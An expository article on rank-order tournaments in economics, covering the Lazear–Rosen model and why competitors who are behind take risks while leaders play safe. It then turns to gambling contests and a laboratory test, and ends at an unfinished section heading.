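# Rank-order tournaments, convex payoffs and risk-taking by competitors who are behind

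## Pay by rank and the Lazear–Rosen model

A rank-order tournament is a contest with prizes fixed in advance and awarded by order of finish, regardless of the margins. Most sporting events and many promotions, grant competitions and research races work this way. Economists study how hard people work in such contests and how much risk they take. A competitor who is behind may lose little by falling further behind, so a gamble that lowers expected output can still be worth taking, while a competitor who is ahead can gain from playing safe. Researchers have looked for this pattern among mutual fund managers, executives with stock options, athletes and laboratory subjects. Some of the same incentives may affect AI developers, whose models are ranked on public leaderboards.

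The theory began with pay inside the firm. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), the economists Lazear and Rosen pointed out that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although nobody's skills improve that much in a day. The winning margin doesn't affect pay either, since a vice-president who narrowly beats a rival gets the same salary as one who wins easily. Standard wage theory has trouble explaining this, because competition between employers should push each person's pay towards the value of what that person produces, and two people who were nearly equal before the promotion should not earn such different sums just after it.

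Lazear and Rosen argued that the president's salary is a prize, so its size need not match what the president now produces. It gives everyone lower down a reason to work, as it did for the president in earlier years.

### Effort and luck in a two-player contest

The model has two workers, j and k. Each produces an output

q = μ + ε,

where μ is effort and ε is luck. (In the 1981 paper μ is the skill a worker builds up before the contest starts, but "effort" is the usual shorthand.) Luck averages zero, and each worker's luck is an independent draw from the same distribution, with standard deviation σ. Effort costs the worker C(μ), and each extra unit costs more than the one before, so the marginal cost C'(μ) rises with μ. The worker with the larger output receives W1 and the other receives W2. The difference W1 − W2 is the prize spread.

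Worker j wins when j's advantage in effort exceeds k's advantage in luck, that is, when μj − μk is greater than εk − εj. Write G for the cumulative distribution of that luck difference and g for its density. Then j wins with probability G(μj − μk), and j's expected reward, net of the cost of effort, is

W2 + (W1 − W2)G(μj − μk) − C(μj).

A little more effort raises the chance of winning at the rate g(μj − μk), and each extra point of probability is worth the prize spread. Worker j therefore keeps adding effort until

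(W1 − W2)g(μj − μk) = C'(μj).

Worker k solves the same problem with the same costs. In equilibrium the two choose equal effort, the difference inside g is zero, and the condition becomes

C'(μ) = (W1 − W2)g(0).

Since efforts are equal, luck alone decides the result and each contestant wins half the time. Both still work, because either would win less often by putting in less effort. Only the spread between the prizes affects effort, so adding the same sum to both prizes changes only whether anyone enters.

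The term g(0) is the density of the luck difference at zero, and it measures how often two equally hard-working people finish almost level. Extra effort changes the winner only in those close finishes. When luck is a bigger part of output, close finishes are rarer, so extra effort is less likely to change the winner and people work less.

When luck is normally distributed, raising its variance always lowers g(0), so the simple rule that more luck reduces effort holds. The rule can fail for other distributions. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, compared two distributions on the interval from −1 to 1. One is a triangle peaked at the centre, and the other is its reverse, with most of its weight near the ends and three times the variance. In a winner-take-all contest with two or three players, both produce exactly the same effort. With four or more, the triangle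 produces less effort, despite its lower variance. In general, for any number of players and any set of prizes, the ranking depends on whether one distribution puts every pair of percentiles at least as far apart as the other does. Stretching a normal distribution does this, so the problem never arose in the standard examples.

### The firm's choice of prizes

Let each unit of output be worth V to the firm. Firms compete for workers until profits vanish, so the average prize equals the average value of output, Vμ. A worker's expected net reward is then Vμ − C(μ), which is largest where C'(μ) = V: the last unit of effort costs exactly what it produces. To get workers to choose that effort, the firm sets

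W1 − W2 = V/g(0).

More luck means a smaller g(0), so the firm sets a larger spread. A spread above V/g(0) is too large, because it makes people work past the point where the extra output is worth the extra effort. A rival firm could then hire them away by offering a narrower spread and less demanding work.

A piece rate of V, meaning a fixed payment of V per unit produced, also leads the worker to choose effort so that C'(μ) = V. For risk-neutral workers, who care only about average pay, the two schemes therefore produce the same effort, output and expected income. Lazear and Rosen described the tournament as a piece rate's expected pay combined with a fair bet in which each worker in effect stakes V/2g(0) and the winner takes both stakes.

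If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent draws has standard deviation σ√2, so g(0) = 1/(2σ√π) and the prize spread that induces efficient effort is 2σ√π·V, or about 3.54σV. For example, if a unit of output is worth $100,000 and effort μ costs μ²/2 in units of $100,000, the marginal cost of effort is μ and the efficient effort is 1. At that effort, each worker produces $100,000 on average and bears an effort cost equivalent to $50,000.

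With σ = 0.5, the spread comes to about $177,000. The winner gets about $189,000 and the loser about $11,000.

If luck doubles, to σ = 1, and the prizes stay the same, effort falls by half. Each worker then produces $50,000 on average while the prizes still average $100,000, so the firm loses money. To restore effort, it must double the spread to about $354,000, which means paying the winner $277,000 and collecting $77,000 from the loser. Few employers could enforce a negative prize, so in very noisy jobs a real firm may have to settle for weaker incentives than would be optimal in the model.

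Too little luck is also a problem. At σ = 0.2, the formula gives prizes of about $135,000 and $65,000. If both workers exert the efficient level of effort, each expects a net $50,000. A worker who does nothing almost certainly loses but still receives $65,000 and has no effort cost, so the efficient level of effort is not an equilibrium. Lazear and Rosen noted more generally in a footnote that contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor.

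Incentives are also weaker when contestants are unevenly matched. If one of the vice-presidents is a full unit ahead in the σ = 0.5 example, the density g at that gap is about 37% of its value at zero, so the return to extra effort for both of them falls to about 37% of its level in an even contest. A larger prize spread or a head start for the weaker player can restore incentives. Lazear and Rosen calculated that, when everyone's ability is known, both types are willing to play each other if the head start is about half the gap in their efficient effort levels, so the stronger player keeps an edge. When firms cannot tell the types apart, the weaker workers all want to join the stronger league, and firms rely on credentials and past performance to keep them out.

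### Reasons to pay by rank

If tournaments only match piece rates, and only for people indifferent to risk, why would a firm bother with them?

One reason to pay by rank is that it is often easier to tell which of two people did better than to measure how much each produced. Salespeople's output is easy to count, and firms typically pay them by the piece. A vice-president's contribution to company profits is very hard to isolate, and Lazear and Rosen thought this was why executives compete for promotion instead. They offered this as an interpretation and did not test it on payroll data.

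Paying by rank also removes the effect of shocks that hit everyone. For example, the sales of two salespeople in the same region might depend on each person's effort, each person's private luck with variance 100, and the regional economy with variance 400. Under a piece rate, both kinds of luck affect pay, for a total variance of 500. In a contest, the regional economy affects both totals equally and cancels out, leaving only the two people's private luck, with a combined variance of 200. The contest is a less noisy measure whenever the shared shock has a larger variance than one person's private luck.

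Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, worked out this trade-off for a risk-neutral employer with any number of risk-averse workers. They treated a rival's output as a standard that varies randomly. The standard is useful when it varies for the same reasons as the worker's own output, but variation specific to the rival only adds noise to the worker's pay.

With no common shock, the best individual contract beats the best tournament. The proof replaces any tournament with an individual contract. For each level of output, the contract guarantees a reward whose utility equals the average utility of the rewards a worker with that output would have received in the tournament. Workers face the same incentives but no longer bear the risk of who their rivals turn out to be, so the employer can provide the same expected utility for less money.

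The tournament is better if the common shock is sufficiently diffuse. For any given common shock, it is also better once there are enough workers, because in a large group rank is an almost exact measure of how well a person did apart from the shock. As the number of workers grows, the employer's outcome approaches that of an employer who could observe the shock directly. The best tournament does not depend on how the common shock is distributed, so an employer can design it without knowing anything about regional conditions.

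Even without common shocks, risk-averse workers may do better under either a tournament or the simple piece rates that Lazear and Rosen considered. A tournament removes the extremes of a worker's income, which cautious people like, but it replaces the middle with two widely separated sums, which they don't. In Lazear and Rosen's calculations, workers with an outside income of 100 (against an average output worth about 1) did better under the tournament when the variance of luck was 1 or less, and worse once it reached 3. With an outside income of 25, the tournament had lost its advantage at a variance of 0.2. For workers whose dislike of a given gamble does not change with wealth, the piece rate was better at every level of luck they considered, assuming normally distributed luck and quadratic costs. Lazear and Rosen acknowledged that these were worked examples rather than a general theorem.

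### When contestants can choose their risk

The analysis so far treats luck as outside the worker's control. Lazear and Rosen state in the first footnote of their 1981 paper that the worker has no choice over σ. They add that allowing a choice would not affect the result for risk-neutral workers, and would matter only for risk-averse ones, who tend to be overly cautious. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, proved the claim about risk-neutral workers wrong.

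The assumption is also hard to reconcile with what competitors do. A vice-president can launch an untried product or improve an existing one, and a fund manager can hold the whole market or a handful of shares. Both choose the spread of their results as well as the average. Describing these choices requires a few statistical terms. The four projects below all have the same average output.

| Project | Possible outputs | Average | Variance | Skewness | Average bonus |
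|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 95 or 105, equally likely | 100 | 25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Bold | 80 or 120, equally likely | 100 | 400 | 0 | 10 |
| Long shot | 90 (nine times in ten) or 190 | 100 | 900 | +2.7 | 9 |
| Rare disaster | 110 (nine times in ten) or 10 | 100 | 900 | −2.7 | 9 |

*Variance* is the average squared distance from the average. The steady project's result is always 5 away from the average of 100, so its variance is 25. The bold project's result is always 20 away, so its variance is 400. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is 5 for the steady project and 20 for the bold one.

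A *mean-preserving spread* makes outcomes more dispersed without changing their average. Moving from the steady project to the bold one is an example. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, defined it as moving probability from the centre of a distribution to both tails while keeping the mean fixed. They proved that a series of such steps is equivalent to adding noise that averages zero, and that it produces exactly the changes every risk-averse person dislikes.

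Having a higher variance is a weaker condition than being a mean-preserving spread. The long shot has more than twice the variance of the bold project but is not a mean-preserving spread of it, because its worst outcome is 90 and the bold project's is 80. Someone mainly worried about falling below 90 would prefer the long shot.

A *convex payoff* is a reward that rises faster with good results than it falls with bad ones. The last column of the table shows a simple case, a bonus of one dollar for every unit of output above 100 and nothing below. The steady project pays a bonus of $5 or nothing, an average of $2.50, while the bold project pays $20 or nothing, an average of $10. The bold project's average output is no higher, but its average bonus is four times as large because somebody else bears the shortfall when the project goes badly. Every convex payoff pays at least as much on average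 after a mean-preserving spread. Higher variance alone does not guarantee this. The long shot, for example, pays a smaller average bonus than the bold project.

*Skewness* measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is positive when the rare outcomes are very good and negative when they are very bad. The long shot and the rare disaster have the same average and variance but opposite skewness. The long shot usually does slightly worse than average and occasionally does far better, while the rare disaster usually does slightly better and occasionally does far worse. Two contestants facing the same rival could easily prefer different ones.

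A competitor can also try several times and keep the top result. The *expected best of N* is the average value of the highest of N independent draws. For a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives it as

N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the density and Φ the cumulative distribution, and the integral runs over the whole line. The factor Φ(x)^(N−1) is the chance that all the other draws fall below x. A table from the University of Washington gives values of 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for twenty-seven. The gains shrink quickly: going from two draws to ten adds almost a full standard deviation, and the next seventeen draws together add less than half of one.

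The same figure applies to the winner of a fair contest. In the σ = 0.5 example, both vice-presidents work equally hard and each expects to produce $100,000, but through luck alone the one who finishes ahead produces about $128,000 on average and the other about $72,000.

For a normal distribution with any other mean and standard deviation, the expected best is the mean plus the standard deviation times the tabulated value. The expected best of ten draws with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 is about 115. Doubling the standard deviation raises the expected best to about 131, although the mean is still 100.

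## Why a competitor who is behind gains from variance

Suppose two vice-presidents are competing for the presidency, and one is ahead with only weeks left in the year. Extra effort can no longer change much, but each can still choose a safer or a riskier plan.

Let d be the leader's advantage in expected final output. The luck still to come has standard deviation σL for the leader and σT for the trailing player, and ρ is the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that their luck rises and falls together, 0 means that it is unrelated, and −1 means that whatever helps one hurts the other. The trailing player wins if their luck exceeds the leader's by more than d. With normally distributed luck, the difference between the two is also normal, with standard deviation

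s = √(σT² + σL² − 2ρσTσL),

so the trailing player's chance of winning is

Φ(−d/s) = Φ(−d/√(σT² + σL² − 2ρσTσL)).

The trailing player's chance of winning is always below one half, but it rises towards one half as s grows. The trailing player therefore wants a large s, and the leader wants a small one. The source of the gap makes no difference. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, likewise advise contestants with low ability, a heavy handicap or poor earlier results to maximise variability.

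### What the trailing player will pay for risk

Suppose the leader is one unit ahead, with output again measured in units of $100,000. If both spreads are 1 and their luck is unrelated, s is √2, or about 1.41, and the trailing vice-president wins 24% of the time. If the trailing vice-president replaces a routine plan with an untried product that has the same average result but three times the spread, s becomes √10, or about 3.16, and the chance of winning rises to 38%.

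The trailing player can prefer the untried product even if it is worse on average. If it lowers expected output by c, the gap widens to 1 + c, and the player still has a better chance of winning with it as long as (1 + c)/3.16 is smaller than 1/1.41, which holds for any c up to about 1.24. The trailing vice-president would therefore give up as much as about $124,000 of expected output for the riskier plan, which is more than the $100,000 that a worker exerting efficient effort produced in the earlier example.

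| Gap | Chance of winning, both spreads 1 | After tripling own spread | Largest acceptable loss of expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 44% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 24% | 38% | 1.24 |
| 2 | 8% | 26% | 2.47 |
| 3 | 2% | 17% | 3.71 |

The acceptable loss is proportional to the gap, so the people furthest behind will accept the worst gambles. Gambling improves a trailing player's chances most when the gap is moderate. The improvement is small when the race is nearly level, because the trailing player already wins almost half the time, and when the gap is very large.

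In equilibrium the rival responds, and both sides may end up with less money. Rtischev's *A Study of How Pursuit of Wealth Rank Distorts Risk Preferences* simulates two people with $169 and $140. Each is offered one random lottery, with an even chance of winning or losing and stakes of up to $120, and decides whether to play without seeing the other's offer. If both maximise income, each gains $10 on average and the poorer one overtakes 28% of the time. If both care first about being the richer one and only then about money, the poorer one overtakes 35% of the time, but their expected gain falls by 55%, to $4.50, while the richer one's falls by only 7%.

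### Why the leader plays safe

By the same formula, the leader gains by reducing their own spread. If both spreads start at 1 and the leader cuts theirs to zero, the trailing player's chance of winning falls from 24% to 16%. If the trailing player has already tripled their spread, the same cut lowers that chance only from 38% to 37%, because the trailing player's luck now dominates the result.

A leader will also turn down profitable risks. If the leader tripled the spread of their output, their expected output would have to rise by 1.24 units just to keep their chance of winning at 76%. A firm that promotes by rank can therefore lose output because the person behind takes bad gambles and the person in front refuses good ones.

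In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) credit Bronars (1987) with first pointing out that when two players can react partway through a contest, the leader has a reason to reduce risk and the follower to increase it. They also prove this for a wide class of distributions, requiring that the players' luck be independent and its distribution continuous, symmetric and single-peaked.

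The proof compares narrow wins with narrow defeats. Suppose a leader is one unit ahead with a fixed score, and the rival's result has a spread of 1. The leader considers a coin flip that adds or subtracts one unit. Winning the flip turns a defeat into a win if the rival would otherwise have finished less than one unit in front, which happens 14% of the time. Losing it turns a win into a defeat if the rival would otherwise have finished less than one unit behind, which happens 34% of the time. Narrow wins are more common than narrow defeats because the rival's results cluster below the leader's score, so a symmetric gamble puts more wins at risk than it can gain. For the trailing player, narrow defeats are more common, so the same kind of gamble raises the chance of winning.

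A lead is an advantage only if there is some limit on risk. If the trailing player could take unlimited risk, their chance of winning would approach one half no matter how large the gap, and the leader could do nothing to prevent it.

### Copying and differing

So far the two players' luck has been unrelated. When it is correlated, a leader may do better by taking the same risk as the rival than by avoiding risk. With both spreads at 1 and a gap of 1, the trailing player's chance of winning falls from 24% with no correlation to 16% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 1% at 0.9. At a correlation of 1, the two players rise and fall together, so the gap never closes. A negative correlation helps the trailing player, whose chance reaches 31% when the two players' luck is exactly opposed.

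The leader's best spread is ρσT whenever the correlation is positive. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 and the trailing player's spread is 1, the leader should keep a spread of 0.5, which leaves the trailing player a 12% chance of winning. Cutting the spread to zero would leave a 16% chance. The trailing player gains nothing by taking a little more of the leader's kind of risk, since that can bring the two results closer together.

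Often a competitor chooses only whether to gamble. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, analysed two players who each choose a safe or a risky strategy, and found that behaviour depends crucially on how correlated the risky outcomes are, as well as on the size of the lead. The formula shows why correlation matters. If the risky strategy has a spread of 1 and the same average as the safe one, and the trailing player gambles, the leader prefers to stay safe when the correlation is below one half and to gamble too when it is above. But if the leader gambles on nearly the same thing, the trailing player would rather stay safe and hope the gamble fails. Each player then has to choose unpredictably, so in any single contest the trailing player may be the one who plays safe.

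*Risk-bearing in a winner-take-all contest* (Rtischev, 2008) recounts how the economists Aron and Lazear compared firms developing new products to two sailboats racing close enough together to share the same wind. The leading boat does best to follow the trailing boat's course, even if another course looks faster, because any change in the wind will then affect both. The trailing boat should take a different course, even one that is likely to be slower.

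*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) uses the same idea to model research races. Two laboratories with fixed budgets each choose between two research paths in every period. If they choose the same path, either both advance one step or neither does, as would happen if both were testing whether a particular ceramic works as a superconductor. Their successes and failures are independent if they choose different paths.

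For example, suppose one path succeeds half the time and the other succeeds 40% of the time. If both laboratories take the better path, the gap stays the same. If the trailing laboratory switches to the worse path, it has a 20% chance of closing the gap by a step and a 30% chance of falling another step behind. The switch widens the gap on average, but it is the only way to catch up.

A laboratory that is far ahead has little to gain from extending its lead and much to lose from being caught, so it wants to follow the same research path as its rival. The laboratory behind has more to gain from catching up than to lose from falling further back, so it wants to take a different path. When two paths are equally promising, each laboratory picks either with equal probability. Cabral proves that when one path is slightly better and the lead is long enough, the leader takes the better path more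 often than the trailing laboratory does, and the lead tends to grow. If one path is much better, both laboratories take it.

Frank (1990), in *When to Copy or Avoid an Opponent's Strategy*, studied the same problem in biology, where rivals such as neighbouring ant colonies divide their resources among several options with uncertain returns. If the side with higher expected returns knows how its rival has divided its resources, it should copy that division exactly. Its share then grows steadily, with no chance of an upset. The weaker side should avoid its rival's choices. If neither can see the other's choices, the stronger side should spread its resources evenly and the weaker side should put everything into one option.

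A leader may also need to gamble when the two players' luck is independent. In Rtischev's 2008 model, the players bet part of their wealth on separate draws of a lottery, and whoever is richer at the end takes a large prize. Suppose they hold $5 and $3, and the lottery has a 30% chance of paying a net $2 for each dollar staked, so it loses money on average. The poorer player stakes slightly more than $1, just enough to overtake the leader if the bet wins. If the leader does nothing, the poorer player overtakes 30% of the time. If the leader stakes a few cents too, the poorer player overtakes only by winning while the leader loses, which happens 21% of the time. The poorer player could raise the stake, but the leader can always afford to respond.

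This does not contradict the proof by Chen and colleagues, because the poorer player's results no longer have a single symmetric peak. They bunch just above the leader's position, where the leader needs only a tiny gain to win. The next section considers players who can choose the whole distribution of their results and so have many more such options.

### More than one rival

In a sailing race between two boats, the leader can protect its lead simply by copying the other boat's moves. With more boats, a leader who copies one rival is still exposed to the others. Cabral notes that tactics are much more complicated in that case, and suspects that the same is true of research races.

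Chen and colleagues show that extra rivals also give competitors less reason to play safe. In their model, several equally able fund managers compete over two periods for a single prize, and all who don't finish first receive the same payoff. Each manager chooses a level of risk in each period, up to a fixed limit, and sees everyone's results after the first. Taking more risk carries no penalty and doesn't change the average return.

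After the first period, the leader has to beat the best of the rivals' final results. Even if each rival is likely to fall short, there is a good chance that at least one gets lucky. The table gives the leader's chance of winning when all the rivals are level with each other and take a spread of 1. The leader can either take the same spread or lock in by cutting it to zero.

| Number of rivals | Lead 0.25, gamble | Lead 0.25, lock in | Lead 1, gamble | Lead 1, lock in |
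|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 57% | 60% | 76% | 84% |
| Two | 41% | 36% | 63% | 71% |
| Nine | 14% | 1% | 34% | 21% |

Against one rival, a leader should protect even a lead of 0.25. Against two, a leader should gamble when 0.25 ahead but protect a lead of one unit. Against nine, a leader should gamble even when one unit ahead, because the best of nine results will usually beat that lead.

Whether the leader should lock in depends on where the lead falls in the distribution of the best rival's result. With two level rivals, the most likely value of that result (its mode) is about 0.51 and its median is about 0.54. A leader below the mode should take as much risk as possible, because the best rival is more likely to finish just above the leader than just below. A leader above the median should always lock in. Between the mode and the median, the better choice depends on how much risk the rules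 allow. With a limit of 1, the leader should switch from maximum risk to locking in at a lead of just over 0.52. Chen and colleagues found no case in which an intermediate amount of risk was best for the leader.

The mode and the median differ because the best of several results has positive skewness. With a single rival and symmetric luck, both equal the rival's expected result. Every leader is above that by definition, so the size of the lead does not matter in the two-player version.

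The trailing players should take maximum risk throughout, whatever the size of the lead. They have no reason to take less risk in the first period either. If three players start level and all have a spread of 1, each wins a third of the time. If one of them takes no risk instead, it wins only when both of the others have below-average luck, which happens a quarter of the time. In a field of ten, a player who takes no risk while the other nine do lowers its chance of winning from 10% to 0.2%. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* gives a more general rule that when fewer than half of the contestants can win, each improves their chances by raising variability and by reducing the correlation with everyone else.

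Competitors have a further reason to take risks early, because whoever gets ahead can later protect the lead by cutting risk to zero. This option is valuable to the extent that it raises the leader's probability of winning compared with gambling. With two level rivals, the increase is zero at a lead of 0.25, about 7 percentage points at a lead of 1, 9 points at a lead of 2, and only about 3 points at a lead of 3, where the leader would almost certainly win anyway. Only the player who is ahead after the first period gets this option, so the first period is itself a winner-take-all contest from a level start, and everyone again takes maximum risk.

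When only two equally able players compete, the amount of risk they take at the start makes no difference, because each will be ahead half the time whatever they choose.

These results imply that if everyone starts at maximum risk, trailing players cannot increase it, so any later gap in risk comes from leaders cutting back. The usual account instead has trailing players responding to an interim rank by taking more risk. Chen and colleagues tested this on mutual funds, where some other models predict that leaders gamble more. A later section covers the test and those models.

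In the several-rivals model, managers can also copy each other's bets. If a trailing manager bets on the market as a whole, the leader can make the same bet and be certain of staying ahead of that manager. If two trailing managers make the same bet, the lower one can never pass the other. Trailing managers therefore prefer risks that nobody else is taking.

### Conditions for the gamble to pay

This assumes that a suitable gamble exists and does not lower expected output too much. A fund manager can add risk cheaply with futures contracts, but a vice-president may have no untried product to launch, or only one that lowers expected output by more than 1.24 units.

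A trailing player with no other way to win will accept a gamble with almost any average return. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which two competitors each pay a running cost to stay in and can advance steadily, take a risky step or quit for good. The title refers to the long throw made by an American football team that is losing with seconds left. Only the competitor in front can win at any given moment. If both advance steadily, the gap never changes and the follower cannot win. So as long as the follower stays in, the risky step is better than the steady one, however low its average return. In the formula, s and the follower's chance of winning are both zero without the gamble.

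The worse the risky step, the smaller the gap at which the follower quits. With no risky step available, the follower quits as soon as the other competitor gets ahead. The leader never takes the risky step unless its average return is higher than the steady step's. If it is slightly higher, the leader takes the risky step only when far enough ahead that the follower is close to quitting, in the hope of ending the race. If it is much higher, both competitors always take the risky step.

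Losing badly must also be no worse than losing narrowly. Suppose the firm dismisses a vice-president who finishes more than three units behind. In the example with a gap of 1, tripling the spread raises the chance of promotion from 24% to 38%, but also raises the chance of dismissal from 8% to 26%. The gamble is worthwhile only if dismissal costs less than about three-quarters of the prize spread. Chen and colleagues omit dismissal from their model, as well as the part of a manager's pay that rises in proportion to assets under management.

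The incentive to gamble is also much stronger near the end. Suppose the trailing player is one unit behind with 25 periods left, and each player's luck has a spread of 1 in every period. The trailing player already wins 44% of the time, because ordinary luck has 25 periods to accumulate. Tripling the trailing player's spread in every period raises this only to 47%, whereas with a single period left it raises the chance of winning from 24% to 38%. The largest acceptable loss is still 1.24 units in total, but that is only about 0.05 per period.

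Time matters even more when gains and losses compound, as they do in Frank's model, because variance then lowers long-run growth. Suppose two ant colonies will go to war after a known number of periods. The weaker colony holds 40% of their combined resources, and each colony has four food sources, each with a variance of 0.1 per period. In Frank's solution, the weaker colony should use only one source if the war is ten periods away or less. With 32 periods left, its foraging should be about as concentrated as an even split between two sources, and with 100 periods, an even split among three. The stronger colony should use all four equally, however far away the war is.

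A competitor who is behind can gain from variance even without a fixed deadline. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson studied a contest with no set end in which players receive a continuing payoff that depends on how far ahead they are. Players' choices affect only the variance of the gap, so taking risks does not reduce their average progress. Patient players play safe when they are sufficiently far ahead and take risks when they are sufficiently far behind.

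## How the prize schedule shapes the gamble

The competitors discussed so far mostly choose how widely their results vary, but not the shape of the variation. Many gambles are lopsided. For example, a casino player with 100 chips can bet them all on one number at roulette, or make small bets until they have 101 chips or none.

*Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) opens with the example of a casino tournament. Each player pays an entry fee and receives the same number of chips, say 100. Whoever has the most chips at the end takes the prize, and the chips are otherwise worthless. If the bets are fair and players can't see each other's piles, a player can choose when to bet and when to stop so that the final pile follows any distribution with an average of 100 and a minimum of zero or more. The floor at zero limits risk, because a player who wants a better chance of a very large pile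 must accept a higher chance of a small one.

### The winner-take-all equilibrium

If everyone kept their 100 chips, they would all tie. One player could then bet until their pile reached 101 or ran out. With fair bets, that player would reach 101 and win 100 times in 101. Feng and Hobson (2014), in *Gambling in contests with random initial law*, use this argument to show that a predictable result cannot be part of an equilibrium. Players have to spread their results over a continuous range.

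The shape of that range follows from the condition that a player's chance of winning must rise in a straight line with the final pile. Only then are players willing to stop at every amount in the range. If the chance were above the line somewhere between two amounts, players would do better to stop there than to gamble between the two amounts, and so many would stop there that the advantage would disappear. If the chance were below the line, players would gamble between the two amounts, and nobody would finish in the gap.

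Let x0 be each player's starting pile and n the number of players. The chance of winning rises in a straight line with the final pile, starting at zero because a player who finishes with nothing loses. On a straight line, a fair gamble gives the same chance of winning as keeping x0, so a player who keeps x0 wins 1/n of the time, like everyone else. The chance of winning with a final pile of x is therefore x/(n·x0). This reaches 1 at n·x0, so nobody has a reason to go higher.

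To win, a player must beat all n − 1 rivals. If F(x) is the probability that any one of them finishes at or below x, then F(x)^(n−1) = x/(n·x0), and so

F(x) = (x/(n·x0))^(1/(n−1)) for x between 0 and n·x0.

With two players, this is a uniform distribution, so each is equally likely to finish with any number of chips from 0 to 200. A player can produce it by picking a random number between 0 and 100 in advance and betting until the pile has risen or fallen by that amount. With more players, the distribution has a long right tail.

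| Players | Highest result | Median result | Chance of finishing above 100 | Standard deviation | Average winning result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 58 | 133 |
| 4 | 400 | 50 | 37% | 113 | 229 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 23% | 206 | 526 |

In a field of ten, each player finishes with 2 chips or fewer half the time. The best of nine rivals will probably have several hundred chips, so finishing with 90 is hardly better than finishing with none. Players give up middling results for an occasional very good one.

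Their gambles are still much smaller than the largest possible one. A player who took a one-in-a-hundred chance at 10,000 chips would win only 1% of the time, compared with 10% in equilibrium.

The number of rivals also matters in Dekel and Scotchmer's *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (1999), which models evolution when only the winner of each group has offspring, who inherit the winner's choice of lottery. In groups of two, a sure payoff of 1 can displace a riskier lottery with the same average, but when many large groups compete separately, the lottery with the best chance of very high outcomes takes over.

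### Gambling at bad odds

Casino bets lose money on average, and Seel and Strack's main result concerns what players do then. In their model, each player's pile drifts by μ per unit of time, with random fluctuations of size σ. Players watch only their own pile, can stop whenever they like, and must stop if it reaches zero. The equilibrium distribution becomes

F(x) = [(e^(−2μx/σ²) − 1) / (n(e^(−2μx0/σ²) − 1))]^(1/(n−1)),

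up to the point where it reaches 1. As μ approaches zero, this turns into the earlier formula. When μ is negative, the chance of winning has to rise faster and faster with the size of the pile, because otherwise nobody would keep playing a losing game.

Players do keep playing. For example, suppose two players start with 100 chips each and bet one chip at a time at close to even odds. The formula gives approximately these results for each player:

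| House edge | Average number of bets | Average loss in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,800 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 860 | 8.6 |
| 5% | 60 | 3.1 |

Expected losses are greatest when the odds are only moderately bad, with the worst case at a house edge of just under 1%. If the edge is tiny, players bet thousands of times but lose little on each bet, and if it is large, they soon stop playing.

Players are willing to play a losing game because they can stop at any moment, and so can quit as soon as they are slightly ahead. Seel and Strack note that if the two players had to fix the length of play in advance, they would not play at all when the odds were against them. With a 1% edge, each player finishes with between 100 and about 131 chips half the time, and with between zero and 100 the other half. Noe and Fang (2015), in *Skewing the odds*, call this kind of gamble "win-small/lose-big".

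Seel and Strack apply the model to private equity managers who compete for a bonus or promotion and whose fund values are mostly private until the funds mature. When good investments are scarce, the managers may keep taking risks that lose their investors money. Investors would lose most when the available investments were only slightly unprofitable. Paying each manager in proportion to their own results would remove the incentive to take these risks.

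In the same model, suppose the bets are fair and one player starts with 100 chips and the other with 60, as both players know. The richer player behaves as if both had 100. The poorer player bets until reaching 100 chips or going broke, and from 100 plays exactly as the richer one does. The poorer player therefore goes broke trying to catch up 40% of the time, and wins 30% of the time overall. When the odds are unfavourable, this extra gambling makes the two players together lose a larger share of their starting chips.

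### A laboratory test of the stopping game

Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, tested these predictions on 240 students at Maastricht University. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, for up to 90 seconds. They could stop it at any time, by hand or by setting upper and lower limits, and had to stop if it reached zero. In each pair, the student with the higher final number won €1.50.

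The chance of an upward move was 49.6%, 47% or 33.8%, depending on the group. The theory predicts that the expected loss is greatest when this chance is very close to 47%.

Every student played ten rounds without a rival in addition to the ten contest rounds. In the rounds without a rival, the chance of winning the same prize was the final number divided by 30, capped at 1. Stopping immediately gave a 50% chance, and any delay lowered it. The table shows averages for the last five rounds of each type.

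| Chance of an upward move | Predicted final number, contest | Actual, contest | Actual, no rival | Did not stop at once, contest | Did not stop at once, no rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 14.54 | 14.69 | 14.24 | 96% | 95% |
| 47% | 13.71 | 12.86 | 12.73 | 82% | 79% |
| 33.8% | 14.53 | 14.70 | 14.36 | 26% | 36% |

The contest results fit the theory well. Students gambled at unfavourable odds, stopped sooner when the odds were worse, and lost most in the middle condition. Their average loss there was 2.1 points, more than the predicted 1.3. They played for an average of 24, 9 and 0.25 seconds in the three conditions, compared with predicted times of 31, 11 and 0.7 seconds.

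However, the students behaved almost the same way without a rival, when the best choice was always to stop at once, so we cannot attribute most of the gambling to the contest. Embrey and colleagues suggest that many students enjoyed gambling, although they chose this explanation after seeing the data.

The middle condition showed some signs of a contest effect. Final numbers were negatively skewed in the contest, as the theory predicts, but not when students played alone. Students were also more likely to stop immediately if their previous rival had finished on exactly 15, and less likely if that rival had finished higher. At the worst odds, the contest seems to have had the opposite effect. After Embrey and colleagues controlled for experience, students gambled less often against a rival than alone.

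### Schedules with more than one prize

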